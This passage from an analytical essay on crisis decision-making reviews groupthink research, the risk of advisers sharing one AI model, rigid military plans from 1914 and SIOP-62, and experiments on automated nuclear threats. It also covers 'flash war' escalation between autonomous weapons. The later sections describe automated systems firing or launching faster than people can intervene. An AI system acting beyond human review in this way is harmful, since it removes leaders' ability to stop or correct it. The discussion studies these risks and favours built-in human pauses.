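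Esser reports that Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested more of the chain in 1992. They used a Q-sort, in which a rater sorts statements about a group by how well each describes it, and compared the results for ten cases with ideal patterns of groupthink and of vigilant decision-making. The comparison confirmed Janis's labels for his five groupthink cases and two vigilant ones. The researchers also classed the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink. They did not find groupthink in President Carter's decision to attempt the hostage rescue in Iran in 1980, even though the rescue failed and eight Americans died.

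When the researchers modelled the causes, faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to the pursuit of agreement, while cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to it. However, the Q-sorts described the groups as existing books portrayed them, and some of the books' writers may have read Janis. The eight decisions McCauley examined all came from cohesive groups, including the two he did not class as groupthink, so cohesion did not distinguish the good decisions from the bad.

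In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow went back to the 19 crises to look for the sources of the errors. They found that errors were associated with a lack of impartial leadership, a lack of methodical procedures, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure towards uniformity. Similar backgrounds and recent failures did not matter. Janis counts overestimation, closed-mindedness and pressure towards uniformity as symptoms of groupthink, so finding them alongside poor handling of information does little to explain what started the process. The results on leadership and procedure are more useful for that.

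Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, coded 31 cases from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. They report that stress and time constraints made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well groups handled information, while the structure of the group and its handling of information did matter. This is a real problem for any account in which haste drives leaders into groupthink. But the study covered foreign policy decisions by groups, so it does not show that leaders decide as well in minutes as in days. A president with a few minutes to answer a missile alarm may have no group to consult.

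### What laboratory groups do

Experimenters can change one condition and keep the others constant. Esser reviewed 11 experiments on groupthink, whose participants mostly decided ordinary questions, such as which employees to lay off or what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer control a class.

The experiments also gave little support to the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. Several found that it had no effect. In one by Carrie Leana, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what Janis predicted, perhaps because people find it easier to contradict a friend than a stranger. Defenders of the theory reply that a shared label or a flattering personality test cannot create the loyalty found in a president's inner circle, and Esser agrees that the experimenters may not have created the right kind of cohesion.

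The evidence about leaders is more consistent. Groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts in one study and proposed fewer solutions in another. In Leana's experiment, groups tended to accept the solution that a directive leader announced early, but members agreed with it less in private. Obedience would explain this result at least as well as groupthink would.

Threat had a less consistent effect. Marlene Turner and colleagues told some groups that trainers might show a video of them to future classes if they performed badly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor threat. In a later experiment, threatened groups made better decisions when they had an excuse for failing. Cabinet members may also fear blame, but a humiliating video is a much milder threat than war.

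Researchers disagree about whether such mixed results refute the theory. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, require all the symptoms to appear and count the theory as refuted when only some do. Ray Aldag later wrote, in a comment on a Wall Street Journal article, that virtually no properly executed research supports Janis's model. Esser treats groupthink as a syndrome, which can be recognised without every symptom, and thinks it is too early for a verdict. His more lenient standard makes the theory hard to disprove, since nearly any failed committee has a few of the symptoms.

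The parts of groupthink theory about leadership and procedure have held up best. Groups do tend to consider fewer alternatives when their leader announces a preference or when they have no method for comparing the options. There is little evidence that close, loyal groups are especially prone to this, although that claim gave the theory its appeal. An analyst studying a crisis team would therefore learn more from who spoke first than from how well the members got along.

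### Whether groups restrain hawks

Even a group free of groupthink may not correct its members' biases. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments on biases that push people towards conflict. These were reactive devaluation, or thinking less of a proposal because the opponent made it; the intentionality bias, or readiness to assume that an opponent did harm on purpose; and a taste for risk when every option involves a loss. All three could have shaped how Red's generals interpreted Blue's alert.

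In the experiment, groups were about as biased as individuals. Neither appointing a leader nor making the group more diverse reduced the biases. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the work challenges the idea of groups as a panacea. A real cabinet might do better or worse, since the groups in the experiment had no intelligence services to consult or careers to protect. But the result makes sense, because if all five ministers assume that Red acted on purpose, discussion gives none of them a reason to think otherwise.

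Which advisers take part in a decision may matter more than how many do. Kertzer (2022) presented a dataset of 2,881 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and argued that advisers' own leanings on the use of force shape what the state does, even though the president decides.

### Remedies and the time they take

Janis recommended that leaders keep their opinion to themselves at the start, and this advice has the best experimental support. But in a 1994 experiment that Esser describes, groups with non-directive leaders took longer to decide, possibly because they raised more facts. In a real crisis, advisers may also know what a president thinks without being told.

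He also wanted one member at each meeting to argue against the favoured option as devil's advocate. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) found that groups using this method made better recommendations on a business case than groups seeking consensus, though the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a genuine dissenter stimulated more original thinking than a person playing the part. President Johnson's officials treated George Ball, who sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam, as their house devil's advocate, which let them listen to him politely without changing course.

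Having separate groups work on the same problem is the slowest remedy. ExComm had time to do this because Kennedy did not need to announce anything for days. Even so, both groups' papers assumed a military response, so they tested only options within limits that everyone had already accepted. Dividing a committee helps most when at least one group is free to question the assignment.

Holding members responsible for the result may also help. In an experiment by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, groups that expected to account for their decision found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. A government facing an ultimatum might welcome the caution but not the delay. Blue's commander has only ten minutes, which is too short for any of these methods. He could still take a few seconds to ask a junior officer what the contact is before giving his own view.

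### Advisers who share an AI model

If several advisers prepare for a meeting by consulting the same AI model, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five advisers has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether an attack is coming, and that their errors are independent. A majority of them will be right 84% of the time. If all five instead adopt the answer of one model that is right 80% of the time, the group will be right less often, even though each adviser will be right more often.

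The errors also become harder to notice. Five independent advisers would all be wrong in about one decision in 400, while the five who share a model would all be wrong in one in five. In those cases a president would hear no dissent and might take the advisers' agreement as strong confirmation, as officers could have done with the matching screens in the 1979 false alarm.

Real advisers are not independent even without a shared model, since they read the same intelligence reports and often went to the same universities. If the five would have made identical mistakes without the model, the group would have been right only 70% of the time, and the shared model is an improvement. The loss also depends on how much the advisers defer to the model. Advisers from the foreign and defence ministries would ask it different questions, and one who used it only to look for gaps in her own argument could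 keep her independence.

There is some evidence that AI makes people's work more alike, though it comes from settings far removed from war. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that writers who received story ideas from an AI model wrote better stories, but the stories were more similar to one another. Buying AI models from several companies may not solve the problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that their errors overlapped substantially, and that more accurate models were especially likely to make the same mistakes. The risk is credible, but its size among national security advisers is unknown.

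### Conformity to a panel of AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to advice from several AIs at once. They recruited 348 online workers in Japan to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Each participant judged 50 cases. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer.

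The AIs were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of questions. Each was right in 70% of the cases, and a language model, GPT-4o, wrote explanations for their answers. The participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time. In the income and dating tasks, their final answers were three or four percentage points more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one. Advice from five AIs did not lead to significantly better answers than advice from one in any task.

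People were much more likely to change their answers when the AIs contradicting them were unanimous. In the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs wrongly contradicted them, but 60% of the time when one AI disagreed with the other two. Dissent also made people less likely to correct their mistakes. Those who began with a wrong answer corrected it 90% of the time when all three AIs were right, but only 46% of the time when two were right and one was wrong. The other tasks showed the same pattern less strongly. In panels of five, a three-to-two split lowered people's confidence and did not improve their accuracy.

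Tsuchiya and Baba interpret this as a mixture of social conformity and sensible pooling of advice. Pooling could explain much of it. If the AIs' errors were independent, a person who is right 64% of the time and disagrees with all three should think the panel is 88% likely to be right. If the person disagrees with a two-to-one majority, that figure falls to 57%. The errors were probably not independent, since the trees for each task learned from the same data, so a unanimous panel deserved less weight than the 88% figure implies. Participants also reported feeling little pressure, averaging below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not change how much people relied on them.

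This experiment was very different from a national security council. Each participant worked alone, for about $5.50, on small questions with known answers, and had no colleagues to persuade or superior to please. The experiment also gave participants several distinct AIs and let them see every disagreement. If five advisers had all consulted the same model, they would each present its answer to the president in their own words, and he could mistake it for five independent opinions unless he asked where it came from.

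## Plans that are hard to change once a crisis starts

Even with excellent advisers, a leader can order only what the armed forces are ready to do. A rigid plan is a prepared course of action that nobody can change or stop within the decision time. If Blue's army needs three days to redirect its missile batteries from the coast to the land border, its plan is flexible in a three-week crisis but rigid in a one-day crisis.

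### How a plan becomes rigid

Moving a large army takes long preparation. In 1914 a single German corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 280 trains, according to the popular history site HistoryNet. The trains shared track, bridges and unloading platforms, so delaying one meant rescheduling many others. A staff that has spent a year on such a timetable seldom has time to prepare a second one as carefully, and soldiers who have never rehearsed an alternative plan will probably carry it out badly.

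Pausing may also put a country at a disadvantage. If Blue stops its trains while Red's keep running, Blue falls further behind every hour. Even if Blue's timetable allowed a stop at every station, its generals would still refuse to stop as long as they thought Red was mobilising.

### July 1914

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The Austrian government blamed Serbia. With a promise of German support, it sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and allowed 48 hours for a reply. The deadline put other governments under time pressure, but the Austrian government was not in the same hurry. Its officials had drafted the proclamation of war long before they sent the ultimatum, according to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy.

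Russia supported Serbia, and on 24 and 25 July Russian ministers approved secret preparations that would let the army mobilise faster. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. The next morning Tsar Nicholas II signed two decrees, one for a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary and one for a general mobilisation against Germany as well. His foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, could publish them if Austria-Hungary did not stop, according to Mental Floss's *The Opening Shots of The Great War*.

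Russia's generals had prepared properly only for general mobilisation. They warned that a partial mobilisation would disrupt the timetable for a general one if they had to switch later. The Tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German Kaiser, Wilhelm II, and ordered it again on 30 July after Sazonov and the generals pressed him.

German generals expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. They planned to march through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east before Russia had fully mobilised, so each day of Russian preparation made their plan less likely to work. Other armies could mobilise and wait, but the first German troops were due to cross a border within hours of mobilisation, as Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* explains. Germany mobilised on 1 August and declared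 war on Russia the same day. Its army invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain entered the war.

### The Kaiser's attempt to turn the army east

On 1 August the German ambassador in London reported that Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had offered to guarantee French neutrality. The Kaiser was delighted and told General Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and that the army would arrive as a "disorganized mob" without supplies. He also feared a French attack from behind, according to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*.

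The Kaiser still ordered the army to stay out of Luxembourg until he heard more from London. King George V then telegraphed that there had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked. So the plan could be halted, at least for a few hours.

General Hermann von Staab, who had run the army's railway department, learned of Moltke's answer only after the war. Outraged, he published a book in 1925 arguing that he could have moved a million men east in ten days. The general staff had stopped updating its main eastern plan in 1913, which casts doubt on HistoryNet's claim that it had a carefully prepared plan for attacking in the east. Staab was also defending his department's reputation, and he had years to solve a problem that Moltke faced without warning. Even if Staab was right about the trains, his argument did not address Moltke's fear of the French.

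Grey had never made the offer, which weakens HistoryNet's suggestion that a different answer from Moltke might have confined the war to the east. A plan that is hard to change can also prevent bad changes. If the German army had been perfectly flexible, it would have set off east because of a mistaken telegram and had to turn round the same night.

### Did the timetables cause the war?

In *War by Timetable* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known case that mobilisation plans led to the First World War. In his account, governments mobilised to frighten one another and then found that their plans gave them no way to stop at a threat. Barbara Tuchman wrote similarly that leaders tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

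*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) explains why the generals had such hurried plans. Repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defender, yet Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly. If attacking is easy, a country gains a lot by mobilising a few days before its enemy and by hiding that it has begun. *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive* (Snyder, 1984) traces this belief partly to the armies' own interests. An offensive plan let a general staff decide in advance how the war would begin, and helped it justify its budget and its independence from civilians.

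The German evidence fits this theory less well than it once seemed to. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg pointed to research showing that Moltke had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle". Some general staff studies had also concluded that the army could not surround and destroy the French. Certainty of a quick victory therefore can't have been these officers' reason for attacking. They may have thought that a quick attack was unlikely to succeed but was still their best option, and that their chances would be worse in a few years, when Russia had finished rearming.

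Trachtenberg also doubts that military schedules took leaders by surprise. The Russians tried to hide their preparations of 24 and 25 July, which suggests that they knew Germany might respond. German intelligence found out anyway, and on 28 July Moltke warned that the military situation was getting worse every day. Trachtenberg thinks the German generals who demanded action were largely reacting to Russia, whereas Fritz Fischer, the historian who did most to blame Germany for the war, had treated their demands as simple eagerness to begin it.

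It is less clear that the Russians understood what a German response would involve. Mental Floss says that Russian leaders thought Germany could mobilise without going to war, as Russia could. This may be compatible with the secrecy, because a government can expect its preparations to provoke a countermove without knowing that the countermove includes an invasion. If so, the Russians escalated deliberately but did not foresee how far the escalation would go.

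Trachtenberg's other objection is that the threat of war produced the serious diplomacy that mobilisation is supposed to have cut short. For most of July, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought Russia was bluffing. He changed course only after he learned of Russia's partial mobilisation on 29 July, and at 3 a.m. the next day he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. But the threat of war also left almost no time to find one. Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilisation ended a political process that might have succeeded, but he rejects the idea that this process was going on peacefully by itself until the generals interrupted it.

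Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker replied to Trachtenberg in the same forum and put much more of the blame on Germany. Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to any settlement because they wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. If he is right, the order in which the armies mobilised matters little, and rigid plans explain only when the war began.

The political scientist Jack Levy takes a position between these views. In a study published in 1990–91, he concluded that alliances, interests and domestic problems had already made war likely by the time of the assassination. Leaders still had a little room to manoeuvre, but it shrank as the crisis went on. On this account, the plans had a real but limited effect on the outcome. With different plans, the leaders might have had a few more days, though nobody knows whether they would have used them well.

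### Plans that removed choice and plans that leaders accepted

A plan removes a choice when a leader wants to do something else but the forces cannot do it in time. The Tsar came closest to this in July 1914. He wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany, but his generals had no good way to do that. Bethmann may have been in a similar position over Liège, the Belgian fortress city that the German army intended to seize within days of mobilising. He apparently learned of this only on 31 July, so he could hardly have weighed the risk before then.

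Most of the other decisions look like risks that leaders accepted. According to *The First World War*, Moltke explained to Bethmann on 29 July that German and Austrian mobilisation would inevitably bring in France, so Bethmann knew the main consequence three days before Germany mobilised. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* says that some statesmen did all they could to start a local war and were willing to risk its spreading across Europe. A course note on MIT OpenCourseWare describes a version of this view in which Germany took a "calculated risk" that went wrong, and classes it as inadvertent war. But leaders who calculate a risk have made a choice, even if they hoped for a better result.

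Rigid plans also gave leaders an excuse, because after a disaster they could say that the railways had left them no alternative. Holsti counted similar claims of having no choice in the messages of 1914. An investigator should therefore look for a leader who asked for an alternative before the war started. The Kaiser did so in Berlin on 1 August, after he had signed the mobilisation order.

### SIOP-62 and the president's menu

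American planners faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. The Single Integrated Operational Plan for the 1962 fiscal year (SIOP-62) was the first to combine the nuclear forces of the air force and navy in one attack. At full strength, the attack would have used more than 3,000 weapons against about 1,000 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. The planners had to time the explosions so that they did not destroy American bombers, and they relied on some weapons to clear air defences from the path of others. They therefore could not safely drop one part of the attack without reworking the rest.

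In 1960 General David Shoup, the head of the US Marine Corps, asked whether the United States could leave China out of a nuclear attack if China wasn't fighting. General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command replied that it could, but that he hoped nobody would think of it because it would ruin the plan. Fred Kaplan tells the story in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983).

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Kennedy on the plan in September 1961, and Scott Sagan published the text of the briefing in *SIOP-62* (1987). The plan listed 14 options, which differed mainly in how many weapons would be ready after a given amount of warning. Kennedy could choose among larger and smaller versions of an enormous attack, but none of them suited a limited war over Berlin, where he faced a crisis that summer.

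Kennedy could also have refused to launch, or ordered officers to improvise something smaller. But preparing a new attack would have taken far longer than a nuclear crisis might allow, so the plan still limited him. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had the plan revised in 1962 to separate attacks on military targets from attacks on cities. Adding options makes a plan less rigid, but it can also make a president more willing to use the plan.

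### What an extra option does

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a survey experiment on about 3,000 American adults. Participants read about an invented ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Most versions gave a number of American soldiers who would die if the fighting continued, from 100 to 40,000. The alternative was a nuclear strike to end the war sooner. Half the participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and half read that it would kill 2 million.

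Later in the survey, participants learned that the military had suggested a revised plan with two possible targets. Everyone could now choose between the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 and the strike that would kill 2 million. The last column below multiplies each death toll by the share of people who chose that option.

| Strike offered first | Support for any nuclear strike, before and after | Average civilian deaths implied, before and after |
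|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6%, then 32.2% | 31,600, then 108,200 |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6%, then 40.0% | 552,000, then about 137,000 |

Adding a smaller nuclear strike made nuclear use much more popular among people who had first seen only the larger one. In this group, 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, which one participant called "kind of like a bargain". But 259 switched from the larger strike to the smaller one, so the average number of deaths fell by about three-quarters. A planner who wants to prevent any use of nuclear weapons would call the new option a failure, while one who expects a president to use them anyway might call it a success, provided that the smaller strike did not lead to a larger war. The survey did not consider that possibility.

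Adding the larger strike hardly changed total support, but 45 people who had chosen the smaller strike moved up to the larger one, which more than tripled the average deaths. The researchers had expected the larger strike to make the smaller one look more attractive by comparison, and a few people did move that way. Total support for "a nuclear strike" can therefore hide a large change in which strike people support.

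Everyone answered the first question before the second, so some may have changed their minds because the military had "suggested" a new plan or because they had had longer to think. They also had no deadline. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues warn that advisers could influence a president's choice by which options they present, even without meaning to. That seems likely, though a president could at least ask who had left something out.

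Participants could always choose to continue the ground war, so they never had to invent a way of avoiding nuclear weapons. Participants in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation did have to, because all three prepared options were strikes. More people held back when the list of options included not launching, according to research that is probably *Choosing to Use Nuclear Weapons*, a manuscript by Weiner, Slovic and colleagues. Slovic and colleagues give no figures from it, so the size of the effect is unclear. They want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" printed on the same page as the strikes and in the same format, which would cost almost nothing.

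### The case for tying one's own hands

Schelling thought that rigidity could also be an advantage, because a threat is more believable if the person making it can't back out. He compared two countries in a nuclear crisis to two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver sees it and can still steer.

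Leaders can also commit themselves in less rigid ways, such as threatening in public, so that backing down would be humiliating, or letting junior officers launch weapons. But someone must still decide to start a nuclear war that could destroy their own country, and the opponent may reasonably doubt that anyone would. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that an automated system could remove more of this doubt. A computer takes the ruinous consequences of launching into account only if someone has programmed it to.

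The Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, is the nearest real example of automatic nuclear retaliation. Once officers switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground vibration and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the country's leaders. If there was no link, authority to launch passed to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. The system was only semi-automatic because that officer still had to act.

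*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls Perimeter fundamentally defensive because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation after an attack had killed the leadership. Like submarines and mobile launchers, Perimeter may even have made it safer for leaders to wait out a doubtful alarm. It also needed signs of an actual explosion, so the sunlight on clouds that caused Petrov's false satellite alarm would not have been enough to trigger it.

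Perimeter was a poor example of Schelling's tactic of throwing away the steering wheel, because Moscow kept the system secret. It could not deter American leaders who did not know it existed. Its main value was to reassure Soviet leaders.

### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether openly automating a threat would make it work better when the threat supports aggression instead of defence. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other AI would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike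 aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the threat was real.

The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 British adults. People who read the automated version put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO crossed the line about 12 percentage points higher than people who read the version with Putin in control. They also put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake about 13 points higher. They were more reluctant to cross the line, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

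A second study of about 1,060 adults left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer made them significantly less willing to cross the line.

The third study asked 117 British members of parliament, who read both versions in random order. They put the chance of a Russian strike at practically the same level with automation (39.1%) as without it (38.5%). Yet they were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* summarises the research as showing that automation made threats more credible and more effective, but for the politicians it made them only more effective.

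This result fits poorly with Schelling's argument that commitment works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The politicians may also have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down from a machine. The study did not test either explanation. The participants also could not respond with a threat of their own, and in a real crisis they would have had to decide whether to believe that the system was switched on.

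Much of the benefit came from making the threat explicit. In the first study, 54% of the public supported crossing the line after the vague warning, compared with 45% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. A government could get that effect without handing any decisions to a computer. But explicit threats also made the public more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons.

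### The price of a false alarm

An automated threat can deter an opponent and still make nuclear war more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Red has attacked one of Blue's allies and threatens a nuclear strike if Blue intervenes. While Red's president controls the decision, there is a 50% chance that Blue intervenes and, if it does, a 10% chance that the president launches. The chance of nuclear war is therefore 5%. Red then hands the decision to a machine that always launches if Blue intervenes. Blue is more afraid to intervene, so the chance that it does falls to 40%. But the chance of nuclear war rises to 40%, because Red's president can no longer back down.

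False alarms make this worse. A machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of mistaking something harmless for an intervention has about a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war during a 30-day crisis. To bring the total risk back to 5%, automation would have to cut the chance of intervention to about 2%. The experiments found much smaller changes in people's willingness to intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz say their results are no reason to adopt such systems.

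A leader might adopt one anyway. He may care more about winning than about the added risk, or expect the other side to give way before he has to run the risk for long. The fear of an accident may even help him, since it gives the opponent another reason to back down. But the machine in the Estonian scenario would act on early warning alone, whereas Perimeter required an actual explosion. A flock of birds or a faulty chip could set off the strike even if NATO had decided to give Putin what he wanted.

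### Rules in software and rules on paper

Software is in some ways more flexible than a railway timetable. Suppose Blue's missile batteries have orders to fire at any aircraft that crosses a certain line without a civilian transponder code, and the defence minister decides during a crisis to spare everything in the airline corridors. If crews apply the rule from written orders, her change has to pass through several headquarters to every crew, and some crews may not receive it for hours. If software applies the rule, an engineer might be able to update every battery within minutes.

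In practice the engineer would want to test the change first. A hurried correction could make the batteries ignore real attackers or fire at the wrong aircraft, and testing it properly might take longer than the crisis. The engineer would then have to tell the minister, as Moltke told the Kaiser in 1914, that the plan could not be changed in time.

Software rules and written orders differ more after something triggers them. The Kaiser could hold his troops back from Luxembourg because an army takes hours to reach a border, and because officers along the way could receive a new order. A battery that applies its rule automatically may fire a few seconds after it detects a contact. An officer with written orders might also notice that their author had not foreseen his situation, and telephone for instructions. Software will apply the rule anyway, unless its designers foresaw the problem. Rules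 in software can therefore be easier to change than written orders before a contact appears, but much harder to stop afterwards. The danger is greater when the other side's systems react just as quickly.

Software can also enforce a pause. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that nuclear-armed states discuss building in automated "firebreaks" in advance. For example, a battery could be programmed not to fire a second salvo until a person had reviewed the first. Such a pause would defeat the purpose of automation for any government that wanted it for Schelling's reasons, since an opponent who knew about the pause would have less to fear. The government might announce that its system had no override and secretly build one in. But opponents would soon learn to suspect this of every such system, and the announcement would become much less convincing.

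## Escalation faster than people can intervene

If Blue and Red both let software fire their missile batteries, each side's software would react to the other's, and nobody would have designed the combined system. A flash war is a hypothetical conflict in which such reactions escalate the fighting before people can intervene. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer imagined armed swarms watching each other at close range, each ready to shoot at the first sign of attack. A glint of sunlight or a sudden turn could start an exchange of fire that nobody had ordered. Paul Scharre of CNAS, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, asked how anyone would end a war "happening at superhuman speeds" and said there were no good answers.

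The argument depends on four claims. First, weapons react faster than people can review the weapons' actions. Second, governments let these weapons use force during a crisis, before a war has begun. Third, nobody can reliably predict how rival systems will interact. Fourth, when leaders learn of a clash between these systems, they believe the enemy intended it. If any of these claims is false in a particular crisis, the more likely result is a skirmish or an accident that people can still contain.

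### Exchanges that grow and exchanges that fade

Whether a clash grows depends on how many shots each side fires in reply, not just on how fast it fires them. In an invented example, each side's batteries answer every shot with an average of 1.5 shots, and each reply takes six seconds. One stray missile then leads to a tenth reply of about 58 missiles a minute later. If both sides instead answer each shot with an average of 0.8 shots, the exchange dies out after about five shots in total, however fast the software is.

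One cautious side may be enough to prevent a runaway exchange. If Blue fires 1.5 shots for every shot it receives and Red fires 0.5, the firing shrinks by a quarter in each full round. But Blue's engineers know only Blue's figure. Red keeps its rules secret and may change them during the crisis, so Blue could test its software for years without learning whether an exchange would grow or die out.

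Rapid escalation can leave people no time to correct a mistake. A colonel who needs three minutes to notice the problem and order a halt could stop a growing exchange if each reply took ten minutes. With six-second replies, the batteries would probably run out of missiles before the colonel could give the order.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

The standard example of automated systems amplifying one another's actions comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous, an American investment firm set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reports that the firm's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

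Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts. They avoid holding much for long, so they soon sold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, which made the firm's program sell faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, for example, the program's sales target rose from 900 to 1,800, even if hardly anyone new wanted to buy. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

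At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the original program was still selling. The regulators thought the pause had eased some of the selling pressure and brought in buyers. That is plausible, but a single recovery after a pause is weak evidence that the pause caused it. Many individual shares also kept falling after the futures steadied, and some briefly traded at a cent.

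Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is going wrong. If the pause helped, it probably did so by interrupting the software's trading and giving other orders time to arrive. Regulators took almost five months to publish their findings on the crash. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, but researchers still disagree about how much he contributed.

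Fighting between Blue and Red would be harder to stop and undo than the crash was. The exchange ran the market, so it could stop buyers and sellers at the same instant under rules they had all accepted. Nobody has the authority to stop Blue and Red together. Blue can halt its own batteries, but if Red's keep firing, Blue only becomes an easier target. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades afterwards, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

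In another way, the comparison with the market crash makes war look more unstable than it is. Traders who switched off their machines during the crash made it worse because fewer buyers remained, whereas a missile battery that switches off reduces the firing. Automated markets also run without a crash on nearly every trading day, but rival armed forces have no comparable record of how their systems interact.

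### How fast the weapons are

Some weapons already fire faster than a person can review each shot, and most of these are defensive. The Phalanx gun on many warships can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself because the crew may have only seconds to respond. The Patriot air defense system has an automatic mode for the same reason.

Travel speed still limits physical attacks. An anti-ship missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes to cover 150 kilometres, and a destroyer needs days to cross an ocean. Software can speed up the decision to launch a missile, but not its flight. Cyber operations come closer to the pace of share trading, since an attack and an automated response can each take less than a second. A clash could therefore start too fast for people to intervene but spread to other regions slowly enough that they could, unless governments had linked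 their systems in advance so that firing in one place triggered firing in another.

### Would governments let them fire?

Governments have good reasons to keep such weapons under close control. A leader who hopes to win a dispute without fighting needs forces that hold their fire when told to, and officers dislike weapons that may do something they did not order. Presidents Biden and Xi publicly expressed this reluctance about nuclear weapons in late 2024, when they agreed that AI should never make the decision to launch them. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* discusses the agreement.

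The reluctance is weaker for conventional defences. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons allowed systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, with operators supervising instead of approving each shot. A ship's captain has an obvious reason to use that mode when he expects a salvo of missiles, as he would in a crisis. Michael Horowitz weighed these opposing pressures in *When Speed Kills* (2019). A state may fear losing control of its weapons, but it may also fear losing to an opponent willing to take that risk.

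Much of the recent evidence that militaries delegate decisions to machines comes from wars already under way. Military Times interviewed Ukrainians who build and use semi-autonomous targeting systems at the front. Their willingness to use such systems against an invader is weak evidence of what a government would allow while still trying to avoid a war. A greater worry is that forces may carry wartime settings into the next crisis because their crews have trained with them and trust them.

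### When machines meet

One of the clearest real cases of automated defences interacting badly involved two ships on the same side. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles towards the American battleship Missouri, which launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar. The nearby American frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

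Each system worked roughly as designed, and both crews belonged to the same navy and could have rehearsed the situation together. Rivals cannot do that, and they hide their software from each other and sometimes try to trick the other side's, so the claim that their interactions are hard to predict seems sound.

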